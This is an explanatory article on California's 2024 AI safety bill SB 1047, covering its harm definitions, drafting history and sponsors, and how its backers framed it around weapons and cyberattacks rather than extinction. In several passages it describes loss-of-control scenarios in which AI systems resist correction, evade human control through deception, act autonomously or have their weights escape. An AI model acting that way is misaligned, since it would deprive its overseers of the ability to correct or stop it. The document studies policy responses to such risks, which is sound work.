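# Why the backers of California's SB 1047 spoke of mass-casualty harms and not of human extinction

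## What was SB 1047, and who was behind it?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. It would have required developers to test these models for severe dangers before release and let the state sue developers that broke its rules. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote it. Both houses of the legislature passed it in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Most of the leading American AI companies are headquartered in California, so the law would have worked much like a national one, and the bill drew far more attention than state bills usually get.

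The bill covered kinds of harm that governments already plan for, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid. Some of the people who helped draft it had also said publicly that AI might cause human extinction.

### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future. The latter includes outcomes that people survive but never recover from, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody can ever overthrow. A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large but bounded harm, such as mass deaths or hundreds of millions of dollars in damage. After a catastrophe, survivors, courts and legislatures can still assign blame and change the rules. Nobody could do that after extinction, so people who take that risk seriously tend to want rules that work before anything has gone wrong.

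Many arguments that AI could cause extinction depend on loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The worry is that developers will build systems more capable than people, that these systems' goals will differ somewhat from the intended ones, and that the systems will resist correction because it would interfere with their goals. In misuse, by contrast, the system does what its user wants, and the user wants to hurt people. Loss of control need not end in extinction. If a system escapes its operators' control and does a billion dollars of damage before someone shuts it down, that is a catastrophe in the bounded sense.

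"Doomer" is a mostly dismissive name for someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity. Few people choose it for themselves.

In California, the author of a bill is the legislator who carries it, and a sponsor is an outside organisation that helps draft and promote it. In Congress, "sponsor" means the legislator, and some websites that track bills use the word that way for California too. Wiener was the author of SB 1047, and three other Democratic senators, Richard Roth, Susan Rubio and Henry Stern, were coauthors. The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

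### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", which were those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and versions of them trained further with enough extra computing power at a cost above $10 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. It had to publish the protocol, but could black out trade secrets and passages that might endanger the public. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm (roughly, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, by routes the bill listed), keep test records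 detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as a theft of the model that made a critical harm more likely, and they could not silence or punish employees who took concerns about such harms to the state. The Attorney General could sue over violations. If a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

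The first penalty for a model that cost $100 million would be at most $10 million, not counting any damages a court might add.

The bill would also have required companies that rent out very large computing clusters to check who was buying enough capacity to train a covered model. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the computing thresholds. Its members would have included an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, an expert in AI safety and a member of the open-source community. The bill also provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant to widen access to AI research, if the legislature later funded it.

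AI companies had already promised in writing to do much of what the bill would have required of developers. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2024 that the simplest way to describe the bill was that it turned voluntary commitments into law. He was referring to commitments that AI companies had made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The podcast's host added that no existing model met the bill's thresholds.

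### From outline to veto

- **13 September 2023.** Wiener published an outline, an "intent bill" that set out aims and left the working detail for the following year.
- **7 February 2024.** Wiener introduced SB 1047.
- **2 April.** The bill had its hearing in the Senate Judiciary Committee. The summary for that hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), describes a version that still created a state entity to oversee the development of powerful models.
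- **21 May.** The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *Votes*, which reproduces the legislature's roll calls. Two Assembly committees approved it in June and July, by 8 to 0 and 9 to 1.
- **19 and 22 August.** New versions appeared on these dates, as LegiScan's *Bill Texts* records. By then the amendments had dropped a planned new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and a rule that developers certify their compliance under penalty of perjury.
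- **28 August.** The Assembly passed the bill by 48 to 16.
- **29 August.** The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30 to 9.
- **29 September.** Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

Sources differ slightly on the final vote in each chamber. For the Senate, *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, the press release from Wiener's office on final passage, gives 29 to 9, while the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* gives 30 to 9. For the Assembly, the blog Astral Codex Ten gives 49 to 15, Wikipedia gives 48 to 16, and the roll call on FastDemocracy's page of the same title lists 48 yes votes. Assembly members may add or change a vote after the count if doing so doesn't change the result, which probably explains the different Assembly figures.

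One senator opposed the bill in May and nine did in August, even though the August version required less of developers. Calvin, who was inside the campaign, also noticed that the opposition got louder even as each round of amendments answered some objection. Newsom's office had been quiet. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that the governor's criticisms would have been welcome while there was still time to change the text.

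### How Wiener came to it

Before 2023, Wiener was best known for housing bills. His interest in AI came out of San Francisco's social life. ChatGPT was released at the end of 2022, and throughout 2023 people in the city's AI scene argued about the technology's future at salons and dinners. *The New York Times*, as Astral Codex Ten quotes it, reported that Wiener went to a series of these salons alongside "young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers". Calvin similarly told 80,000 Hours that people at San Francisco get-togethers talked a lot about AI risk, and that Wiener was "really taken with" it.

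Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and supported the bill, says that someone asked his ex-girlfriend to explain AI risk to Senator Wiener. She worked out her pitch in the car on the way to his office, and some months later she heard that he had taken it to heart and was thinking about how to help. Alexander got most of the rest of his account from anonymous people on the bill's side, so it is a partisan history, but it matches Calvin's on the salons, and Calvin worked with Wiener on the text. Wiener therefore probably first heard about AI risk from people who had extinction in mind, well before anyone drafted the bill's definition of harm.

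By Calvin's account, Wiener first published the intent bill, then looked for organisations that could turn it into detailed legislation and contacted the three that became sponsors. They supplied technical detail, but Calvin says Wiener wanted to understand and agree with each part of the approach, unlike some legislators, who leave such detail to staff and outside groups.

### The three sponsors

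The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that does technical research and is directed by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks. Of the three sponsors, it had by far the clearest public record on extinction. In May 2023 the Center published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who laid the foundations of modern AI, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

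The statement did not explain how AI would cause extinction, so people who disagreed about the mechanism could easily sign it. Besides AI, it named only pandemics and nuclear war, which governments have spent decades preparing for. The Center also wrote about AI risks in more detail. A few weeks later, Hendrycks and two colleagues published a long overview of catastrophic AI risks, which covered malicious use, competitive races between developers, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control, with prominent discussion of biological weapons and cyberattacks. So the Center was already writing about catastrophes short of extinction, as well as extinction itself, before it backed SB 1047.

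Signing the statement did not reliably predict support for SB 1047. Hinton and Bengio both endorsed the bill, but OpenAI and Google opposed it, as Astral Codex Ten recounts, and Anthropic held back until the August amendments had met much of what it had asked for.

Sneha Revanur founded Encode Justice in 2020, as a teenager, to campaign against a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that score how risky a defendant is to release. The group objected that such scores can build racial bias into decisions about who stays in jail. It first focused on algorithmic discrimination and surveillance, which were already causing harm, and later took up the dangers of more advanced AI. By 2024 it described itself as a movement of a thousand young people, with members on every inhabited continent.

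Economic Security California Action belongs to the Economic Security Project, a national group known for promoting guaranteed income and opposing monopolies. The California group was interested in who owns AI and who benefits from it. Alexander credits it with the idea for CalCompute, which would let academics and others train useful models without having to raise money from venture capitalists. When the bill passed, the group's director, Teri Olle, spoke of holding "Big Tech accountable" for its "unchecked power", a complaint that doesn't depend on AI endangering anyone's life.

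Alexander, who considers the Center for AI Safety part of his own movement, jokes that Economic Security "isn't part of our conspiracy" and guesses that someone made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety advocates' in one bill. Whether or not there was a deal, the coalition was mixed from the start, and only one sponsor had built its public identity around extinction. A youth group that began with biased bail algorithms and an economic justice group that distrusted large companies could both campaign against an AI-assisted attack on the power grid without first deciding whether AI might kill everyone.

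## Which harms did the bill's text name?

SB 1047's testing duties, ban on unsafe releases and whistleblower protections all depended on the definition of "critical harm". The California Legislature's final text lists four kinds. A harm counts only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, "caused or materially enabled" it.

### The four clauses

The weapons clause covers the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon "in a manner that results in mass casualties", and sets no dollar threshold. A radiological bomb that hurt few people but closed a city centre for a year would count only if it fitted the catch-all clause at the end of the list, however much the clean-up cost. Inside Global Tech, a law-firm blog, mistakenly summarised the bill as if the $500 million test applied to weapons too.

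The cyberattack clause covers mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage, from attacks on critical infrastructure. The model must either carry out the attack or give "precise instructions" for it, so a general explanation of how power-station software works would not be enough. Critical infrastructure means any physical or virtual system or asset so vital to California that losing it would have a "debilitating effect" on the state's security, economy, health or safety. This closely follows a long-standing federal definition but refers to the state instead of the nation. It would cover the power grid, the water supply and probably large hospitals, but not a chain of clothes shops.

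The autonomous-crime clause has the same two thresholds. It applies when a model acts "with limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and kills or badly injures people, or damages or takes property. The conduct must also be something that would be a crime under the Penal Code if a person did it, and the crime must be one that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Because the test treats the conduct as if a person had done it, a court could probably have avoided deciding whether software can intend anything. The drafters changed this test several times. The February version covered any violation of the Penal Code, a committee proposed in June to limit it to serious or violent felonies, and the final wording falls somewhere between the two. This clause comes closest to covering loss of control, though it also applies to a model that a criminal starts and then leaves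 to run by itself.

The catch-all clause adds "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. Courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those already on it. A judge would therefore probably have applied the clause only to violent or destructive events, such as a bombing campaign planned with a model's help.

The bill then excludes three kinds of harm. The first is harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have got without a covered model. The second is harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not add materially to the danger. The third is harm that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable.

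### How many casualties are "mass casualties"?

The introduced, June and final texts all use the phrase "mass casualties" without defining it, although all three define "person". In normal usage, casualties include the injured as well as the dead. The anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people and made 17 others ill, and lawyers could have argued either way about whether a similar attack caused "mass casualties". California's later law, SB 53, sets a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, according to a summary by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

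The lack of a set casualty threshold would have made little difference to many tests. A developer checking whether a model can help someone grow a dangerous virus doesn't need to know whether the threshold is 20 victims or 200, because a virus that spreads to 20 people can usually spread to 200. A model would have been harder to judge if the worst it could plausibly lead to was a chemical attack with 30 victims.

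The text doesn't define "damage" either, so although the $500 million figure looks more exact, the two sides in a lawsuit could have disagreed over whether to count lost business and ransom payments along with wrecked equipment. From 2026, the figure would have risen each year with California's consumer prices.

### The outline and the executive order

Senator Scott Wiener's outline of September 2023 had no thresholds of this kind, judging by his office's press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*. Companies would have had to test their most advanced models for risks from "malicious use" and "unintended consequences", and would have been liable if they failed to take precautions against either. The release mentioned the misuse of biology, chemical weapons and cyberattack code, but also a much smaller harm, a phishing scam against elected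 officials. Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose founder, Paul Christiano, is known for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control.

Nearly seven weeks after the outline, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order required reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold that SB 1047 later used. It also defined a class of powerful general-purpose models by the serious risks they might pose, and gave three examples:

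- making it much easier for non-experts to design, acquire or use CBRN weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software weaknesses automatically;
- evading human control or oversight through deception.

Wiener said his bill drew heavily on this order, according to KQED's *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*. The sponsors also said on their question-and-answer page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that the order called for actions similar to those in the bill. The bill's clauses on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime match the order's three examples in the same sequence. The order can't have been the only source, since the outline had already named biology, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, but it gave the drafters a federal list to cite.

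The bill's drafters added dollar and casualty thresholds, which the order's definition lacked. They also replaced the order's description of a model that escapes human control by deceiving people with one of a model that commits very costly crimes with little supervision. Such crimes are easier to prove in court, where a judge can establish that a theft took place and add up the losses. The change also meant that escaping control was no longer a listed harm unless it led to something expensive or deadly.

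### From "hazardous capability" to "critical harm"

The main versions compare as follows.

| | Outline, September 2023 | Introduced, 7 February 2024 | Amended, 5 June 2024 | Final text, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main term** | Safety risks | Hazardous capability | Hazardous capability | Critical harm |
| **Dollar figure** | None | $500 million for cyberattacks and autonomous crime | Same, rising with inflation from 2026 | Same as June |
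| **Casualty test** | None | Mass casualties, for CBRN weapons only | Same as February | Mass casualties, for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime |
| **Causal link** | Malicious use or unintended consequences | Model could "enable" a harm that would be much harder to cause without a covered model | Nearly the same | Model "caused or materially enabled" the harm |
| **Exclusions** | None | None beyond the "much harder" comparison | None beyond the comparison | Accessible information; other software; harms the developer did not contribute to |

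The phrase "critical harm" was in the bill from the beginning, but in the introduced text it only referred to the harms listed under "hazardous capability". A hazardous capability was a model's ability to help cause one of those harms "in a way that would be significantly more difficult" without a covered model. This was a test of marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools such as a search engine. The bill's 5 June version kept the test almost unchanged.

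*SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, pointed out that under this test the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Comparing a model with a search engine makes sense when the model supplies information, but much less sense when the model itself does the harm. Wiener and the sponsors told the committee that they had meant to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere. The committee's amendments therefore replaced the general comparison with an exclusion for harms from publicly accessible information.

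The committee called its solution imperfect. The solution would give advanced AI some of the protection that Section 230, a 1996 federal law, gives websites for what their users post. It also did not account for the possibility that information found online had originally come from another advanced AI.

The same amendments added mass casualties to the cyberattack and autonomous-crime clauses, which had previously measured harm only in dollars. Under the February wording, a cyberattack on hospitals that killed hundreds of patients but did modest monetary damage would have qualified only under the catch-all clause. LegiScan lists a new version of the bill on 20 June, two days after the hearing.

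The June amendments also made the bill's treatment of autonomous models more consistent. The bill as introduced barred a developer from starting to train a model if there was an unreasonable risk that "an individual, or the covered model itself" might use its hazardous capabilities to cause a critical harm, but its rule on releasing a model mentioned only individuals. The amendments replaced this rule with a ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm, whether or not a person was directing it. The plainer "critical harm" wording thus dealt better with a model acting on its own, though "hazardous capability" may sound more like a term from AI safety research.

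In August the drafters narrowed the causal link. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that if a criminal modifies a safe model to make it dangerous, but could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer has not "materially enabled" the harm. This brought back part of the old marginal-risk test as a question about causation. The amendments also limited the exclusion for public information to what an ordinary person could reasonably get, so a developer could not escape responsibility by showing that a specialist might have found the same material.

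### Human control and the missing words

California bills often open with findings, in which the legislature states why a law is needed. One of SB 1047's findings was that future development in AI, "if not properly subject to human controls", might be used to create new threats to public safety and security, such as biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and weapons with "cyber-offensive capabilities". The wording was the same in February, in June and in the final text. KQED quoted the finding to explain what the bill was about.

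The finding that mentions "human controls" is about control over the development of AI, which could simply mean regulation, and about people using the results to make weapons. It doesn't describe loss of control in the sense of a system that resists its operators. That idea appears more clearly in the operative parts of the bill. The reportable safety incidents in the final text included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), if the incident demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. A developer's safety protocol also had to address the possibility that someone could use a model to modify models or create another covered model in a way that might lead to a critical harm.

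The words "existential" and "extinction" appear nowhere in the introduced bill, or in the findings, definitions and developers' duties of the June and final versions. However, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for the bill's April hearing, summarised the Asilomar Principles, which include recognising that AI's risks are "potentially catastrophic or existential". AI researchers and others drew up these guidelines at a conference in 2017, and the legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution.

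The official papers on SB 1047 were also much blunter than the bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee first mentioned "the more catastrophic possibilities" that had alarmed experts. Later in its analysis, it called regulation especially urgent because of the "existential risks" that many people saw in AI, and it reproduced the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in full. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted that passage in its June analysis, which opened with a letter from current and former employees of AI companies warning of "the loss of control of autonomous AI systems potentially resulting in human extinction". The committee repeated those words and called the amended bill a strong framework for oversight in the face of that danger. Wiener's statement in the same document mentioned neither extinction nor existential risk.

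Any Assembly member who read the first page of the analysis knew that the bill had something to do with human extinction. The analysis might also have mattered in court, because California judges can consult committee analyses when a law's wording is unclear. A judge unsure which harms were of "comparable severity" would have found human extinction discussed there at some length.

### Five cases under the final definition

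If someone used a covered model to engineer and release a virus, and thousands of people fell ill, the weapons clause would apply unless the model supplied only information that an ordinary person could reasonably have got elsewhere. Calvin gave expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to make a bioweapon as an example of help that would count. Each paper might be public, but an ordinary person could not put them together. *My takes on SB 1047*, a LessWrong discussion, contains two readings of this exclusion. Under the first, a developer could be liable for publicly accessible information that an ordinary person wouldn't know. Under the second, the exclusion covers whatever an ordinary person could get access to with the help of smaller models that the bill didn't cover. Since those models already put almost all available information within reach, a covered model would have to do something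 close to original intellectual work before its developer was responsible. Calvin's example would probably count under either reading, but under the second the exclusion would grow as the smaller models improved.

If criminals had used a covered model in a ransomware attack that cost a hospital chain $300 million, the loss would have been below the bill's $500 million threshold. The attack would have been a critical harm only if it also caused mass casualties or belonged to a series of attacks on critical infrastructure that together passed $500 million. The developer could still have faced a penalty. The bill required developers to guard against unreasonable risks of critical harm, and the Attorney General could seek a penalty for any breach that harmed people or property, even if the loss was below $500 million. For example, if the developer had released a model that posed an unreasonable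 risk of a $2 billion attack, and the release led to this smaller one, the state could have sued over the smaller one.

If a model ran a bank fraud for months with almost no supervision and took $600 million, the autonomous-crime clause would apply, since the loss is large enough and fraud requires intent. The committee's June wording probably would not have covered this case, because ordinary fraud is not generally on California's lists of serious or violent felonies. Even the final clause would not cover a very similar fraud in which a gang directed the work closely and used the model only to write convincing messages, and a court might well hesitate to call a fraud a grave harm to public safety.

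The bill covered human extinction without naming it. If an AI system escaped its operators' control and killed everyone, that would count as "mass casualties", a term with no upper limit. The weapons clause would apply if the system used a pathogen, and the cyberattack clause would apply if it destroyed the power grid with cyberattacks. Almost any other method would also qualify, because the system would be killing people without human supervision, which would be murder if a person did it. Before release, a developer would therefore have had to assess whether its model was reasonably capable of causing extinction, just as it would for an attack on the grid.

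The final text put extinction and a $500 million loss in the same legal category, but it did not necessarily require the same precautions against both. It required developers to take "reasonable care", and ordinary negligence law expects more care when the possible harm is larger. A court could therefore have expected far more of a developer whose model might kill everyone.

Over several decades, people could lose their influence as companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems that make them better and more cheaply. Voters and workers would gradually become unable to take those decisions back. Nobody would have built a weapon or attacked the power grid, and every step would have been legal. If the loss were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe even though everyone survived. The bill's clauses on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous crime would not apply.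 The catch-all clause would require a grave harm to public safety and security that a covered model caused or materially enabled, and the Attorney General would have to show this for one of hundreds of models, none of which had done anything wrong.

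## How did the backers describe the bill, and was it what they believed?

Although SB 1047's definition of critical harm covered human extinction, Senator Scott Wiener and the sponsors rarely mentioned extinction when they campaigned for the bill. They talked about biological weapons, attacks on the power grid and the promises that AI companies had already made. Wiener's office promised "clear, predictable, common-sense safety standards" in its February 2024 press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, and was still using the phrase "common sense" after the veto in September. Between those dates, Wiener explained the bill in three long public letters and a series of interviews, and the sponsors' staff also gave interviews.

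### A light-touch bill

By May 2024, critics on social media were claiming that the bill would send AI developers to prison. Wiener answered them on 20 May, the day before the Senate vote, in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024). He wrote that he had designed the bill to be "as light touch and pro-innovation as possible", and he listed several stricter ideas, adding "I rejected that" in brackets after each. Those ideas would have made developers pay for any damage their models did, however careful they had been, required them to get a state licence before releasing one of the most advanced models, and let any member of the public sue them over harm.

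He repeated the point at a town hall soon afterwards. According to Transformer's newsletter report on the event, *Wiener*, he said that advocacy groups had pressed him for tougher rules, and that he had refused to require licensing because he didn't want the government deciding which models companies could train.

In a July interview for Vox, Wiener told Kelsey Piper that the bill was "a serious bill" and "a big bill", but "not hardcore". Nathan Calvin, of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, similarly told Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast in August that the bill was "pretty remarkably modest and deferential to companies". In the same answer, he called it a significant step forward, about as big as the European Union's AI Act.

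These claims don't contradict each other, because a bill can ask for little and still matter a great deal as the first of its kind. But whether the bill was light depended on what people compared it with. Wiener and Calvin compared it with licensing and automatic liability. Four prominent supporters, in an open letter that KQED quoted, called it "remarkably light-touch" relative to the scale of the risks. By that measure, the more danger a reader saw in AI, the lighter the bill would look. An investor who expected no catastrophe would have compared it with having no such law, and would have seen new tests, paperwork and grounds for the state to sue.

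### Concrete risks and existing promises

Wiener also wrote in the open letter that the bill dealt only with "concrete and specific" threats of catastrophe, and only with marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond existing tools. Instructions for making a bomb wouldn't count, because anyone can find them with a search engine, but designing a new biological weapon and working out how to release it without getting caught would.

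He conceded to sceptics that existing models could not do such things, that the next generation "probably won't either", and that perhaps no model ever would. In that case developers would have to do little more than run tests. Calvin made much the same argument to Rodriguez and compared the bill to house insurance, which people buy without being certain of a fire. He estimated that compliance would cost a single-digit percentage of the cost of training, or $1 million to $9 million for a $100 million model. Rodriguez replied that it was rather dismissive to treat the bill as free if the dangers turned out not to exist. Still, people who disagreed about the odds of a catastrophe could accept the insurance argument and support the same bill.

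Wiener also wrote that one collision had destroyed trust in the driverless-car company Cruise to the point that it had to stop operating, and that an AI disaster could do the same to the whole industry. He developed this argument on 1 July in a letter to two of the bill's loudest critics, the startup investor Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In the letter, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) called the bill "focused, narrow, and light touch" and warned that the industry might lose its "license to experiment" if trust collapsed. The argument was aimed at investors, and it works only for catastrophes that people survive, because an extinction would leave nobody to boycott AI products.

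Wiener most often argued that the bill merely held companies to their promises at the White House and in Seoul. He told investors, Congress and reporters this in almost the same words each time. The argument was awkward for the companies, because they could hardly call the tests impossible or pointless after promising to do them. When an interviewer asked how anyone could test an open-source model well enough to satisfy the bill, Wiener said that he was no technologist and that Meta, which releases such models, said it was already doing the testing.

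In the open letter he also cited President Biden's executive order, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that was writing guidance on AI testing. Readers who distrusted a state senator on AI, or had never heard of the Center for AI Safety, might still take these sources seriously.

### "I'm not a doomer"

Neither the May letter nor the July letter contains the words "doomer", "existential" or "extinction". Wiener had already chosen to focus on concrete harms when he began publicly denying that he was a doomer. He denied it in the Vox interview and again in August, as opponents used the label more.

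He told Piper that some opponents contradicted themselves by calling the dangers science fiction and anyone who cared about safety a cult member, then complaining that they couldn't possibly accept liability if the catastrophes happened. While making this point, he said he was excited about AI and "not a doomer in any respect".

A few weeks later, the law professor Kevin Frazier asked Wiener for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that someone gives to AI causing a disaster on the scale of human extinction. The exchange appears in Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), a podcast that the legal site Lawfare released on 5 August. Wiener didn't give a number. He recalled that Lina Khan, then head of the Federal Trade Commission, had said 15 percent, which he called "still concerning", and that other people said 40 percent or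 1 percent. He said he was "not focused on doomsday" and was not a doomer. He preferred to talk about criminals shutting down the power grid or the banking system, which he said was not a matter of robots taking over and was something "people can get their heads around today".

That last remark is the closest Wiener came to explaining his choice of language. He picked harms that people could easily picture. He didn't say other harms were impossible, and someone who finds a 15 percent chance of doom concerning hasn't dismissed the idea. Someone who put the chance at 5 percent could truthfully deny being a doomer and still consider extinction a serious danger.

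Calvin was more careful not to say what he believed himself. In August he said in KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" plausible. He pointed instead to catastrophes in which hackers or foreign states used AI to take down critical infrastructure or design biological weapons. He also said that many eminent scientists were worried.

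### The exchange with Zoe Lofgren

Wiener gave his fullest answer on existential risk to Zoe Lofgren, a fellow Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress. She was her party's senior member on the House committee that handles science and technology. In a letter of 7 August 2024, Lofgren (2024) told him that the bill seemed "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored risks she called demonstrable: misinformation, discrimination, sexual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses. She also objected that the science of testing was too young to support legal duties and that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-source models, though she liked CalCompute and the whistleblower protections.

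In her next sentence, Lofgren wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or harmful weapons resulting from advanced models. Mass casualties from a weapon are a limited catastrophe, so she was apparently using "existential" for any AI disaster that had not happened yet. In support she cited a paper by Sayash Kapoor and others on the effects of open models. It was probably one of the works Wiener had in mind in May, when he credited researchers at Stanford and Princeton with the idea of marginal risk. If so, Wiener took the question to ask about a model from the same research that Lofgren cited for the lack of evidence so far.

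Wiener replied four days later. His *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) complained that certain opponents regularly dismissed the bill's supporters as doomers with far-fetched fears out of science fiction. He wrote that the bill was about "severe and very tangible" dangers, such as models that helped people create new pathogens or carry out cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banks. Existential risks of the *Terminator* kind, whatever people thought about them, were "not the focus of this legislation".

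Wiener chose the word "focus" well, because it would have been wrong to say that the bill did not apply to extinction. He declined to debate whether the danger was real, and the reference to the film made that easier. People who worry about extinction mostly fear loss of control, and few of them expect robot soldiers. Wiener set aside the scenario that is easiest to ridicule and did not address the serious concern about loss of control.

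Later in the letter he described the harms as "catastrophic (though not necessarily existential)". An engineered virus would most likely leave the great majority of people alive, but his wording allows for one that wouldn't. None of his other public letters that year distinguished catastrophic from existential risk.

Wiener relied mainly on evidence from people outside the AI safety movement. Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, had said that technology companies shouldn't decide "the fate of our national security and maybe the fate of the world". Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, expected AI models to be able to create novel pathogens soon, and an expert who had tested one model's knowledge of biological weapons reported that such tools had gone from "absolute crap" to "quite good" within a year. Wiener added that OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST all treated chemical, biological, radiological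 and nuclear weapons as possible AI dangers. This was good evidence that models were improving and that informed people were worried, but it could not meet Lofgren's test, which was whether the harm had already occurred. By citing Rice, Wiener also brought much larger stakes into the letter than he claimed in his own words.

He told Lofgren that these were the same types of risk as in Biden's executive order. His examples did appear in the order, but he left out its third example, models that evade human control.

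His reply to the charge of neglect was stronger. Congress often packs many subjects into one large bill, he wrote, but California's legislature usually takes them one at a time. He listed nine other AI bills from that session, on subjects including deepfakes, election misinformation and discrimination by automated systems, and said that about 30 were still moving forward. Some of the companies fighting SB 1047 were also fighting those bills. He also pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had recommended licensing advanced models, a stricter requirement than Wiener was proposing.

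### What each audience heard

The backers' examples stayed much the same whoever was listening, but only some audiences heard about models acting on their own.

| Date in 2024 | Audience | Speaker and source | Dangers named | A model acting on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | AI developers and researchers | Wiener's open letter (Wiener) | New weapons; $500 million in damage to infrastructure or from cybercrime | No |
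| 1 July | Investors | Wiener's letter to Y Combinator and a16z (Wiener) | "Catastrophic harm", without examples | No |
| 5 August | Lawfare's listeners | Wiener, to Frazier and colleagues | Weapons, cybercrime, attacks on the grid and banks | Only robots, which he set aside |
| 11 August | Congress | Wiener's letter to Lofgren (Wiener) | New pathogens, attacks on the grid and banks | Only the *Terminator*, which he set aside |
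| August | KQED's audience | Calvin, to KQED | Attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons | Only the *Terminator*, as an optional belief |
| 19 August | 80,000 Hours listeners | Calvin, to Rodriguez | Weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous havoc | Yes |
| 29 September | The public, after the veto | Senator Scott Wiener's office | Cyberattacks, weapons, "automated crime" | Partly |

Wiener's summaries of the bill tended to leave out the autonomous-crime clause, the one closest to loss of control. In the open letter he mentioned damage "as a result of cyber-crime", and on Lawfare he again spoke of cybercrime. Most people would take that to mean criminals using computers, which is nearly the opposite of a computer system committing crimes by itself. On a podcast he may have been shortening a long definition from memory, but he had more time to choose his words in the letter. After the veto, his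 office used the more accurate phrase "automated crime".

Wiener handled the shutdown requirement similarly. A developer would want to be able to shut down every copy of a model if it started acting against the developer's wishes, or if criminals were misusing it. Wiener never described a situation in which somebody would need to do this. In all three letters he focused on where the requirement did not apply, because open-source developers feared that they would have to control copies they had already given away. He told Y Combinator and a16z that the phrase "kill switch" was "evocative but misleading".

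Calvin gave the fullest list of the risks the bill addressed when Rodriguez interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with a large social impact. Many of its listeners already take extinction from AI seriously. He named weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure, and AI systems "autonomously causing different types of havoc and evading human control", but said nothing about extinction. He was summarising the executive order, a public document, so the list was not a private message for sympathetic listeners. He also told Rodriguez that many people in the AI safety community wanted stronger measures, such as licensing or government testing.

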